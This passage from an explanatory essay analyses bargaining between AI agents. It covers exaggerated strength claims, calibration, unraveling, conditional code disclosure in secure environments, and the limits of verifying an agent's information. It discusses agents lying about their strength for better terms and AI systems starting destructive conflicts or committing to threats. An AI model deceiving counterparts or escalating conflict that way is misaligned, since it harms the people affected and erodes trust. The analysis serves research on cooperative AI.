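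S will make the generous offer as long as more than two-thirds of the opponents who say 80% are strong, so almost 150 of the 700 weak opponents can lie without causing a war. If more lie, S makes the low offer to everyone who says 80%, and all 300 strong opponents fight, just as they would have if nobody had said anything.

Conversation calibration would protect S from being fooled, since the training method keeps a side's own forecasts calibrated whatever the other side says. If all 1,000 opponents say 80%, S will learn that the statement is uninformative and continue to put its own chance of winning at 48%. But agreement requires both sides to be conversation-calibrated, and these opponents are not, since they would win only 52% of the contests in which they say 80%. Statistical correction cannot recover the truth either. Shi and colleagues show that one can correct exaggeration if different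 beliefs still produce different statements, but here strong and weak opponents say the same thing.

Rewarding accuracy might not restore honesty. If a weak opponent says 80% instead of 40%, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.16, but a successful lie gains it an extra 0.4 of the good. To deter the lie, the score would have to count more than 2.5 times as much as the good. Even then, a successful lie leads to a settlement, so there is no outcome to score.

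### Proving strength without giving away an advantage

AI agents might overcome this problem by proving their claims. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay about AI systems with general intelligence, Clifton suggests that such systems could let opponents inspect copies of them.

Sometimes the ability to prove strength is enough to reveal everyone's strength. Suppose one side, S, faces an opponent whose chance of winning is 75%, 50% or 25%, and the opponent can get better terms by proving its strength. An opponent with a 75% chance will provide proof. S will then lower its estimate for any opponent that stays silent, so one with a 50% chance will want to prove that it isn't the weakest. An opponent that still stays silent must have a 25% chance. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

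Unraveling can fail if the proof also reveals a vulnerability. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds this possibility to Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model. D has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measure its strength will also discover which. Suppose, using invented numbers, that S gains 0.05 and D loses 0.2 if S makes a sneak attack on the right place, while S loses 0.1 if it attacks the wrong one. S will not attack without knowing the location, because it would lose 0.025 on average. If the inspectors find the weak point, S will attack.

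A strong D that admits inspectors therefore gets an offer of 0.7 and then loses 0.2. It does better by keeping them out and fighting, which is worth 0.7. S makes the only offer and never gives D more than war is worth to D, so D gains nothing from proving its strength, and even a minor vulnerability would be enough to deter it from admitting inspectors.

D might agree to an inspection if S could bind itself not to exploit the results. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make this kind of *conditional disclosure*. Each side uses a program that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's program will do the same and carry out an agreed settlement. If the other side deviates, the program withholds the secrets and punishes that side. They prove that an equilibrium can deliver any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect under this punishment. This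 includes efficient outcomes, in which no resources are wasted on fighting.

Two programs that each wait for the other to cooperate could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program sometimes cooperate unconditionally and otherwise simulate the other to see what it would do. The programs use a shared random signal so that they cooperate unconditionally at the same time. Unconditional cooperation makes them slightly exploitable. If its probability is 1%, a side that deviates can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

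The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but the sides still have to choose its terms. Clifton mentions a lottery in which D's chance of getting the whole good equals its true chance of winning a war. In the bargaining example, the lottery would give S 0.48 on average, less than the 0.52 it expects from making a low offer without knowing D's strength, so S might refuse to take part. A settlement that gave 0.75 to a strong D and 0.32 to a weak one would leave S with 0.55 on average and make everyone better off. But the sides may still fight if they commit to different terms before learning each other's commitments. Clifton treats such incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict that better disclosure does not remove.

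### Whether agents could verify what they are shown

An agent that shares its code must also prove that the code controls its behavior. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that sharing code could reveal an agent's secrets before its opponent has disclosed anything. They suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure computing environment. The copies would read each other's code and report only what both programs had agreed to release. If a copy tried to transmit anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

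Inspecting an agent might reveal how it makes decisions, but it would not show that the agent's information was true. A government could give its agent inflated reports about its troops, and inspectors who understood the agent perfectly would find only that it believed the reports. Checking the quality of the army would still require evidence from outside the agent. Clifton acknowledges that it may be difficult to verify that a party has disclosed its actual private information.

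DiGiovanni and Clifton's result also requires agents to be transparent and able to make commitments, and they wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions met these requirements. An agent's commitments may be implicit in the parameters of a neural network, and independently trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Even very advanced agents might be too complex to check if the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run demanding simulations of them.

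Clifton also warns that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. A side that takes time to build a more transparent agent could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Partial progress toward transparency might even increase the damage, because agents that can commit more credibly may more often commit to carrying out threats.
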